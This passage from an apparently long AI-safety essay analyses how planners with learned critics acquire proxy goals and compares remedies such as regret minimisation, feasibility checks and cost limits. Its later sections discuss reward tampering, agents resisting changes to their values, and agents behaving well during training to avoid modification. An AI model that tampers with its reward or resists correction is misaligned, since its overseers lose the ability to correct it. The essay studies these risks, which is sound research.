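Armstrong and colleagues used disagreement between reward hypotheses to let a person choose the intended goal. Their system, ACE, trained on CoinRun levels with the coin at the end, then explored 50 new levels with the coin elsewhere and no rewards. It produced two hypotheses about the reward, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for reaching the coin. A person compared a high-scoring image from each and picked the coin. After more training on that hypothesis, the agent collected 71.7% of randomly placed coins, compared with 59.1% for the standard agent. An agent that maximised the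 average of the two hypotheses, without a human choice, collected 65.4%.

This is a test against a proxy goal, but the company that owns the algorithm ran it on only one game and has published few details of how the algorithm works. A planner with a fixed intrinsic cost would not need a person to identify the reward. Its designers could train several critics to disagree as much as the data allowed, then run the agent from states where they disagreed to see which critic was right.

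### Familiar states and reachable targets

Another approach keeps the agent near states that resemble the critic's training data, as Dreamer 4's behavioural prior and VPFlow's restricted search do. The agent then misses some chances to improve on past behaviour.

A rule that favours familiar states does not protect against a proxy that was present throughout training. In the new district, the neighbour's ramp looks more like the places where the robot delivered before than the customer's steps do, so such a rule could make the robot even more likely to stop at the ramp. Research on these restrictions has so far focused on performance and overestimation.

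For planners that generate their own target states, Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues (2024), in *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning*, developed the feasibility check that Zhao also presents in the November 2025 thesis. A separate network, the evaluator, estimates how many steps the agent needs to reach target g from state s. It learns by bootstrapping:

D(s, g) ← 1 + D(s′, g),

where s′ is the next state. D is 0 once the agent reaches the target and infinite if the episode ends elsewhere. The network outputs a probability for each number of steps up to 16, so the planner can read off the chance of arriving in time and discard targets for which it is too low.

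The evaluator needs examples of failure, because if it trained only on targets that the agent had reached, it might judge impossible ones to be reachable. Zhao and colleagues therefore took half of its training targets from the same episode, a quarter from other episodes of the same task, and a quarter from the network that proposes targets to the planner.

One test of the evaluator used a game where the agent must find a sword and a shield before fighting a monster. The agent can't put either item down, so once it has the sword, it can't reach any state without the sword. For a planner called Skipper, about 3% of the proposed targets were impossible in any circumstances and about 5% were unreachable from the agent's current state. With the evaluator, Skipper chose such targets less often and performed better on new levels. A planner called LEAP showed the same pattern in another environment.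 The evaluator also helped an agent called Dyna by rejecting imagined transitions before they could affect its value estimates.

The evaluator adds one network calculation per target, and after a rejection the agent has to generate another target or explore at random. It checks only whether the agent can reach the target. The neighbour's ramp is reachable, so the robot's plan would pass. The experiments are good evidence that the evaluator helps prevent planning for impossible states, but they did not test whether the agent preferred the wrong reachable state.

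### More varied training

Varied training can remove the ambiguity that gives rise to a proxy goal. Langosco and colleagues found that randomizing the coin's position in just 2% of CoinRun training levels greatly improved goal generalization, and that randomizing it in more levels helped further. As a baseline, they estimated how often an agent that couldn't see the coin would run into it by accident. Agents trained with the coin always at the end missed it somewhat less often than such an agent would, so even they were responding to the coin a little.

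Designers have to know what to vary, or vary enough things to include the right one by chance. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* studies training that automatically searches for informative levels. In that paper, a level is *distinguishing* if some policy that is optimal for the proxy gets a return on the true goal that is more than a chosen amount C below the best possible.

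Ordinary training maximises average return, so it can leave a proxy goal in place if few training levels distinguish the proxy from the intended goal. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and a mouse is trained to find cheese that is in the corner of the maze in 99% of levels. A policy that always goes to the corner is optimal in those levels and loses at most 1 in each of the others, so its average return is at most 0.01 below the best possible. If training stops once the average return is within 0.02 of the best, it can stop at this policy.

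After deployment, the cheese may be elsewhere in 90% of levels. If the policy loses more than 0.5 in each of those, its average return is more than 0.45 below the best possible average. The paper's first theorem generalises this example and shows that training can produce such a policy, but not that it will, since the outcome also depends on what the network learns most easily.

Training can instead minimise the largest *regret* across levels, where regret is the best possible return in a level minus the return the agent gets. The policy can observe which level it is in, so a perfect policy would have zero regret in all of them. If training comes within ε of that minimum, regret is at most ε in every level, and so average regret is at most ε for any mixture of levels the agent later meets. The corner-seeking mouse fails this standard because missing the cheese in even one level is enough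 to fail.

The guarantee covers only levels that the training process can produce, and it requires correct rewards in the distinguishing levels. A planner with a fixed, correct intrinsic cost meets the reward requirement. The guarantee also assumes that the process always finds the level with the most regret. If it finds a level with slightly less regret, the bound weakens in proportion.

The experiments used two approximations to this ideal. One stores the levels with the highest estimated regret and repeatedly trains the agent on them. The other, called ACCEL, also makes small random changes to stored levels. The experiments ran each method with two estimates of regret. The practical estimate compares the agent's current return with the highest return it has achieved in that level, while the idealised estimate uses the exact best possible return instead of the highest achieved.

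With ordinary training on random levels, the mouse kept going to the corner until about 10% of levels were distinguishing. With all the regret-based methods, it learned to find the cheese when 1% were. In a second environment, where the proxy was a dish that usually held the cheese, ordinary training already succeeded at 1%. ACCEL with the exact calculation was robust in all three environments for every proportion tested, down to one level in 100,000.

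In the third environment, a version of Keys and Chests, ACCEL with the practical estimate did worse than ordinary training. High returns are hard to achieve by chance when chests are scarce, so the highest return so far was a poor guide to the highest possible return. The methods also need distinguishing levels to appear during training. When there were none at the start, ACCEL could prevent the proxy goal only if its random changes could create them.

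The paper suggests that a value network might help estimate regret. If designers used the critic's estimate for the best possible return, regret would become that estimate minus the actual return, and training would concentrate on the states the critic overrates. This could correct a planner's critic as well as its policy, but no one appears to have tested this.

### Cost limits at every simulated step

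Designers can also restrict which plans the critic is allowed to rank. Besides scoring each plan as usual, the planner rejects any plan in which some simulated state exceeds a fixed limit:

c_j(s_k) ≤ d_j for every limited cost j and every step k = 1, …, H.

For the robot, c_1 could be the force of contact with a pedestrian, and d_1 could be zero. Then the robot could not choose a plan with a simulated collision, however much the critic overestimated the plan's value.

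The critic has as much influence as before over the choice among permitted plans. Driving to the neighbour's ramp breaks no limit, and waiting there loses 1 point per step, the same as driving. Limiting the total points lost over the three simulated seconds would not help either, since a plan that waits loses no more than one that drives on. The designers could forbid long stops away from the customer's address, but only if they had foreseen the problem.

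The limits also don't cover what happens after the last simulated state. Suppose the robot travels at 2 metres per second and can slow down by 0.5 metres per second every second, so it needs 4 metres to stop. A pushchair blocks the narrow pavement 4.5 metres ahead. If the robot drives on for half a second and then brakes, it covers 4.44 metres in its three-second simulation. The plan contains no collision, so the planner permits it. But after the first half second of driving, the pushchair is 3.5 metres away and the robot can no longer stop in time.

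An accurate critic would have given that plan's end state a very low value. The designers can avoid relying on the critic by requiring every plan to end with the robot at rest. If the predictions are right and nobody walks into the robot, it can then always finish its previous plan and remain stopped. But it must be able to stop within the 2.5 seconds left after its next action, which limits its cruising speed to 1.25 metres per second.

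Limits on a plan apply to predicted states, so they cannot protect a pedestrian the world model fails to predict. They can prevent specific harms while the agent pursues a wrong goal, but the critic still determines that goal. No experiment appears to have tested whether such limits reduce the damage from a known proxy goal.

### Which remedies researchers have tested against proxies

The agents in the experiments on proxy goals all acted from a trained policy without planning. A remedy that worked for them may not have corrected their critics, since the CoinRun actor and critic had learned different proxies. Running the feature-editing test on a planner's critic before and after each remedy would show more directly whether the remedy corrects the critic.

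| Remedy | Main cost | What the experiments measured |
|---|---|---|
| Longer horizon | More model error and a harder search | Performance |
| Ensembles and pessimism | Can steer the agent away from good but unfamiliar states | Overestimation and performance |
| Staying near familiar states | Less room to improve on past behaviour | Overestimation and performance |
| Rejecting infeasible targets | An extra network, and new targets after rejections | Choice of impossible targets, and performance on new levels |
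| Choosing between reward hypotheses | Access to new levels and a human choice | Proxy goal in one game |
| Randomizing a feature | Designers must include the right variation | Proxy goals in CoinRun and a maze |
| Minimizing the largest regret | Needs good estimates of the best possible return | Proxy goals in three grid worlds |
| Cost limits at every step | Designers must foresee the harm, and the agent may have to act more cautiously | No known test against proxy goals |

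## Whether a wrong critic amounts to a different goal

Almost all the direct evidence on proxy goals comes from agents that do not plan. The claim that a planner would acquire one from a faulty critic therefore rests mainly on an argument:

1. The planner chooses the plan with the highest score.
2. The critic supplies much of the difference in score between plans.
3. The critic can be systematically wrong in new situations.
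4. The agent therefore competently pursues what the critic favours, even where the intrinsic cost does not favour it.

### Testing the premises

A planner chooses the best plan it finds, which may not be the best one available. This matters little to the argument, because a weak search makes the agent worse at pursuing its goal but doesn't change the goal. The first premise, that the agent chooses among plans, fails for Dreamer, whose actor selects actions without searching. Experiments in CoinRun showed that an actor can learn a different proxy from the one its critic learns.

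The second premise holds in some situations and not in others. To end in state B instead of state A, a planner will accept extra simulated cost of up to

γ^H [V̂(B) − V̂(A)].

As the collision example showed, the critic therefore affects the choice mainly when plans have similar simulated costs. But the limit applies only to one simulation. A robot waiting at a ramp loses 6 points in each plan, but it replans every half-second, so its total loss has no limit.

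In *The technical alignment problem* (last revised January 2026), AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes gives a general reason for the third premise. Many value functions fit the same history of rewards but generalize differently. For example, an agent that loses reward when it gets caught lying could learn that lying is bad or that getting caught is bad. Byrnes adds that an intelligent agent keeps thinking of new plans, and its critic is least equipped to evaluate those. The CoinRun critic is good evidence that such mistakes happen, but it doesn't show how often they happen in planners.

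The three premises don't establish the conclusion on their own, because a critic's error can change the agent's plans without changing where it ends up. The robot that planned to stop at an overrated ramp drove past it once its simulation reached beyond the ramp. A place becomes a destination only if the robot stays there after it arrives.

Suppose the robot loses 1 point per step wherever it is, does not discount, and cannot reach the customer's door within its horizon of H steps. Waiting at state x scores −H + V̂(x), and driving to state y scores −H + V̂(y). The robot therefore stays at x only if x is a peak in the critic's estimates, meaning that no state it can reach in H steps has a higher estimated value. An overrated state that isn't a peak may affect the route, but the robot will move on.

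### Three marks of a proxy goal

An accurate critic can assign a high value to something the intrinsic cost doesn't reward, such as a charging point on a long route, because charging makes later deliveries possible. The agent shows a different goal only if it keeps pursuing something that has stopped leading to low cost.

Ngo and colleagues say a policy plans towards internally represented goals if it consistently chooses behaviour by predicting whether that behaviour will lead to some favoured set of outcomes. Their example is PlaNet, which has a learned reward model but no critic. They would count desirable outcomes as PlaNet's goals if the reward model has learned robust representations of them, but they say it is unclear what PlaNet learned. The end states a critic rates highest could also count as goals if the agent pursues them consistently.

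Three marks in an agent's behaviour would help to separate such a goal from mere error:

- **The agent reaches the same outcome from many starting points.** Unrelated errors would send it to different places.
- **It works around obstacles to that outcome.** A memorised sequence of actions would usually fail when something blocked the way.
- **It persists when the intrinsic cost stays high.** This counts only if a cheaper course of action is open to it.

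A ball that rolls into the same hollow from every side has the first mark, and a robot with a flat battery may appear to have the third. Testers should therefore look for all the marks together, in situations where the suspected proxy and the intended goal would lead to different behavior.

For a clear case, suppose the robot's critic treats reaching a ramp as a delivery, so that V̂ is minus the number of steps to the nearest ramp. Its designers start it at 20 places in the new district, and it stops at a ramp every time. When they put a builder's skip on the pavement, it drives around. They then leave it at the neighbour's ramp, 40 steps from the customer's door. Waiting scores −6, because the robot loses 6 points in the simulation and the critic predicts no further loss. Driving six steps towards the door scores −12. After an hour of waiting, the robot has lost 7,200 points, whereas delivering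 the parcel would have lost it only 40.

The robot has all three marks, but its goal is still a mixture, because it delivers parcels when the customer's door is close enough and otherwise looks for ramps. If the door were four steps from the ramp, the planner would simulate the delivery, score it at −4, and carry it out.

The marks also don't show which component is at fault. The CoinRun agents arguably had all three marks, but their behaviour came from the actor rather than the critic. In a planner, testers could replace only the critic with a more accurate one and check whether the behaviour stopped.

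The TwoRoom agent that planned by plain distance to a goal picture is a doubtful case. It often got trapped far from its goal and stayed there, so it seems to have the third mark. The first mark requires ending up in the same place from different starts, but the low-distance areas may move when the goal picture changes. The second mark was not tested, because the wall stood between the agent and the user's goal, and there was no added obstacle between the agent and the place where it got trapped. The distance formula was also not a trained critic. "Stuck" describes this agent better than "pursuing another goal", even though it had found a peak in its terminal value.

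### When a better world model helps

Ngo and colleagues warn that a better world model can do harm when the reward model is biased. The warning also applies to a wrong critic, as long as the planning horizon stays the same. But designers with a more accurate world model can also simulate further ahead, and a longer horizon affects errors in the critic differently from errors in the reward model.

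In the earlier example, a robot whose critic overrated a ramp by 8 points got stuck there if it simulated six steps, but not if it simulated ten, because waiting loses a point of real reward with each extra step. If a reward model instead gave the robot half a point for every step at the ramp, each extra simulated step would make waiting look better.

To get the full benefit, the designers would have to use the critic only at the end of the simulation. The robot then drives on if it simulates at least nine steps, whereas it needs 16 if it adds the critic's estimate at every step, as in LeCun's formula. A fixed intrinsic cost and a terminal critic therefore give the agent some protection that Ngo and colleagues' example lacks, provided the simulation runs far enough to include the correct costs.

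### LeCun's case for designed objectives

LeCun holds that agents are controllable if they search for actions that meet designed objectives. In August 2025, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton proposed giving AI systems something like maternal instincts. LeCun called this a simplified version of his own idea, according to TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are vital for keeping AI under human control*. LeCun would build systems that can act only "towards completing objectives we give them" and within guardrails. He considered submission to humans and empathy the two most important guardrails.

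LeCun also wanted many simple rules, such as not running people over and not swinging an arm near people, especially while holding a kitchen knife, according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*. In a Paris talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he said such systems should be controllable and safe by design, and contrasted this with fine-tuning language models.

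LeCun's position was much the same in April 2026, when he was executive chairman of the start-up AMI Labs. His slides for a lecture at Brown University describe agents that search for actions to accomplish a task, with guardrail objectives that implement safety constraints (LeCun, 2026). He warned that choosing actions without being able to predict their consequences might be dangerous (Brown University, 2026).

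This is a good argument for applying a fixed cost to simulated actions. If the world model predicts a collision, a rule against running people over can reject the plan whatever the critic estimates. But designers shape the critic's estimates only indirectly, by choosing its training method and data, and its estimates in a new district depend on how it generalizes. The robot at the neighbour's ramp obeys every guardrail and still doesn't complete the objective its designers gave it. LeCun's claim therefore also requires that the critic remain accurate enough where it decides between permitted plans.

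### Generalizing twice

Byrnes made this objection in 2023, in *LeCun's “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. LeCun's paper gives few details, so Byrnes first guessed how LeCun might intend designers to build a drive such as empathy. People could label video frames according to whether nearby humans were happy or in pain. The designers could then train a network to predict the labels, freeze it, and include it in the intrinsic cost.

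In such an agent, the frozen network must correctly judge scenes unlike those that people labelled, and the critic must correctly predict the intrinsic cost of plans unlike those the agent has tried. The delivery robot has a simple cost, so only its critic has to generalize.

Byrnes argues that planning makes both difficulties worse. An agent that enjoyed films of happy people might edit them until strange textures got an abnormally good score from the frozen network. Similarly, an agent capable of inventing technology would consider plans unlike anything in its past. If the critic mistakenly predicted a very low cost for one of these plans, the agent's search for good plans would tend to find it.

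In the comments, a reader objected that LeCun's cost module takes in the agent's internal representation of the world instead of raw images. Byrnes replied that both problems would remain, although the first might become less severe. He also wondered how the cost could stay fixed if the representation kept changing as the agent learned. This is a real difficulty for LeCun's design, because updating the encoder, the network that produces the representation, could change the cost of the same scene even if the cost formula stayed the same.

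The earlier calculations on search support Byrnes's claim that a planner can find rare errors, and KataGo is an example of extensive search failing to correct a systematic one. But a planner could exploit unrelated errors on different occasions without showing any of the three marks. Byrnes's prediction of "weird and a-priori-unpredictable motivations" also concerns agents that consider a much wider range of plans than TD-MPC2 does, and nobody has tested it on such an agent.

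Penalizing unfamiliar plans would reduce the problem. In *RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI* (July 2026), Byrnes expects developers to weaken any such penalty eventually, because they want these agents to come up with new ideas. This prediction may not hold for every developer, since a delivery company might well be content with familiar routes.

### Leventov's additional modules

Roman Leventov's reply to Byrnes, *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* (2023), proposed an "Altruism Controller". The controller would record how much of a plan's score in each context usually comes from concern for people and how much from instrumental considerations, such as power and resources. If the instrumental contribution was unusually large, the agent would reconsider the plan at a higher level or reconfigure its actor. Leventov said this offered no guarantee, since the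 controller could fail or the agent could tamper with it.

To address the critic's anomalies, he suggested relying more on scientific models than on intuitive guesses, and continually bringing humans' and agents' models into agreement. The critic could also have separate components to evaluate a plan's reasoning in fields such as ethics, physics and game theory. He admitted that humans disagree about these fields, and doubted whether a network could learn them by imitation.

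Byrnes answered that he couldn't see, even vaguely, what code would implement this. He didn't think disagreement between humans was the main obstacle, because even if only one person's opinion mattered, he wouldn't know how to write a component that judged plans as she would. Leventov later developed his ideas further in a post on training such an agent from a language model's outputs.

A monitor like Leventov's might notice a plan with an unusual mix of motives. It would probably miss the ramp, because the critic's preference for ramps was a normal part of the robot's scores throughout training. Additional trained components could help if they made different mistakes from the critic, but they would have to generalize to new situations too.

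### Accurate forecasts of the wrong thing

Byrnes has described the problem in similar terms since *My AGI threat model* (2021). *Outer alignment* is about whether the reward function reflects the designers' intentions, and *inner alignment* is about whether the value function accurately represents the expected reward. By this definition, the robot that seeks ramps has an inner alignment problem.

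*The technical alignment problem* points out that a more accurate critic can be worse. If an agent could hack its reward signal and set it to infinity, a critic that perfectly predicted future reward would rate that plan very highly. A critic that failed to predict this reward would be misaligned by definition, but its designers would prefer it.

The same difficulty could arise in a planner with a fixed cost. Suppose the robot could make its cost module output zero from then on. The planner scores simulated states with the original function, which still adds a point for every step with the parcel on board, so tampering would not lower the total within the planning horizon. But if the critic had trained on costs recorded after such tampering, it would correctly predict recorded costs of zero. Its estimate could then lead the planner to choose tampering. LeCun's requirement that nothing may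 modify the intrinsic cost would prevent this if engineers could enforce it. Otherwise, they would have to train the critic on the costs the original function would have assigned.

Byrnes also argues in the July 2026 essay that, in most versions of model-based reinforcement learning, a part of the reward function that has never been active does not influence what the agent currently wants. For a planner like the robot, this is true only beyond the planning horizon. Even if the robot has never touched a pedestrian, its fixed cost function penalizes every simulated collision within the horizon. The critic has had no collisions to learn from, so it may not penalize those beyond the horizon.

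### Comparison with mesa-optimization

*Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, introduced the terms inner and outer alignment. The paper is about *mesa-optimization*, in which training produces a model that searches for ways to achieve an objective, though nobody programmed it to search. The model's objective may differ from the one its designers used in training.

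A planner with a learned critic shares the second feature but not the first. Its designers wrote the search and know which network estimates the terminal value, so nobody has to find a hidden optimizer to show that the agent optimizes something.

Byrnes considers this difference useful. In the comments on his 2023 essay, he writes that even if the world model and the value function both consist of uninterpretable numbers, engineers know where each is stored, what it does and how it is updated. He calls mesa-optimizers a more exotic problem, which he thinks is unlikely in model-based agents and can be mitigated. In the failure he regards as central, the world model, critic and planner all work as usual, and the agent still chooses a harmful plan.

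Another commenter warned that the labels could mislead, because the actor and the critic might each learn some ability to plan, information about value might leak into the world model, and the actor might maximize something other than the critic's output. The CoinRun agent supports the last point. TD-MPC2 also trains its representation partly to predict value, so its world model and critic aren't entirely separate. Editing a state and measuring the critic's response is still far easier than finding an unknown objective inside an unknown search, but it may not reveal everything the agent has learned to value.

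### Forecasts and goals

One could object that the robot doesn't have a different goal, because a critic is only a forecast. The robot still aims for low intrinsic cost but is mistaken about how to get it, and training will correct the forecast when it fails.

If an agent keeps learning, its critic's error can be a wrong forecast that experience corrects. Suppose the critic is right everywhere except at a ramp 40 steps from the door, which it values at 0. The robot waits there, and after each step its critic's estimate moves a tenth of the way towards the target −1 + V̂(ramp), so it falls by 0.1 points per step. After about 340 steps, a little under three minutes, the estimate drops below −34, the value of the place six steps closer to the door, and the robot drives on.

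If the designers had frozen the critic, the robot would still be there. The description "it seeks ramps" is more useful for predicting where the robot will go in another district than "it seeks low cost but is mistaken". To repair the robot, the designers should still treat the critic's estimate as a forecast, because they need to correct the critic's training and can leave the intrinsic cost alone. The third mark must therefore be judged against how long that correction takes. An agent that persists for three minutes while its critic learns gives much weaker evidence of a proxy goal than one that would persist indefinitely.

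Continued learning also doesn't help if the agent avoids the situations that would expose the error, or if the first mistake is irreversible. Byrnes's 2021 threat model assumes that the value function keeps learning after deployment, but he argues that a sufficiently capable agent may also try to prevent changes to its values, because keeping its present goals helps it achieve them.

Ngo and colleagues describe a related possibility, that an agent with the wrong goal might behave well throughout training so that its designers would not modify it. The agent would have to know about its training and plan far enough ahead to benefit after training ended. An agent that pursued the same goal only in the short term would reveal that the goal was wrong, and training would correct it.

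The delivery robot meets neither condition. Its world model predicts pavements and pedestrians, and its search ends after three seconds. Some agents with a short search could still behave this way, because a critic can carry information about much later events. But the world model would have to represent the agent's training, and the critic would have to give lower values to states that lead to a correction.
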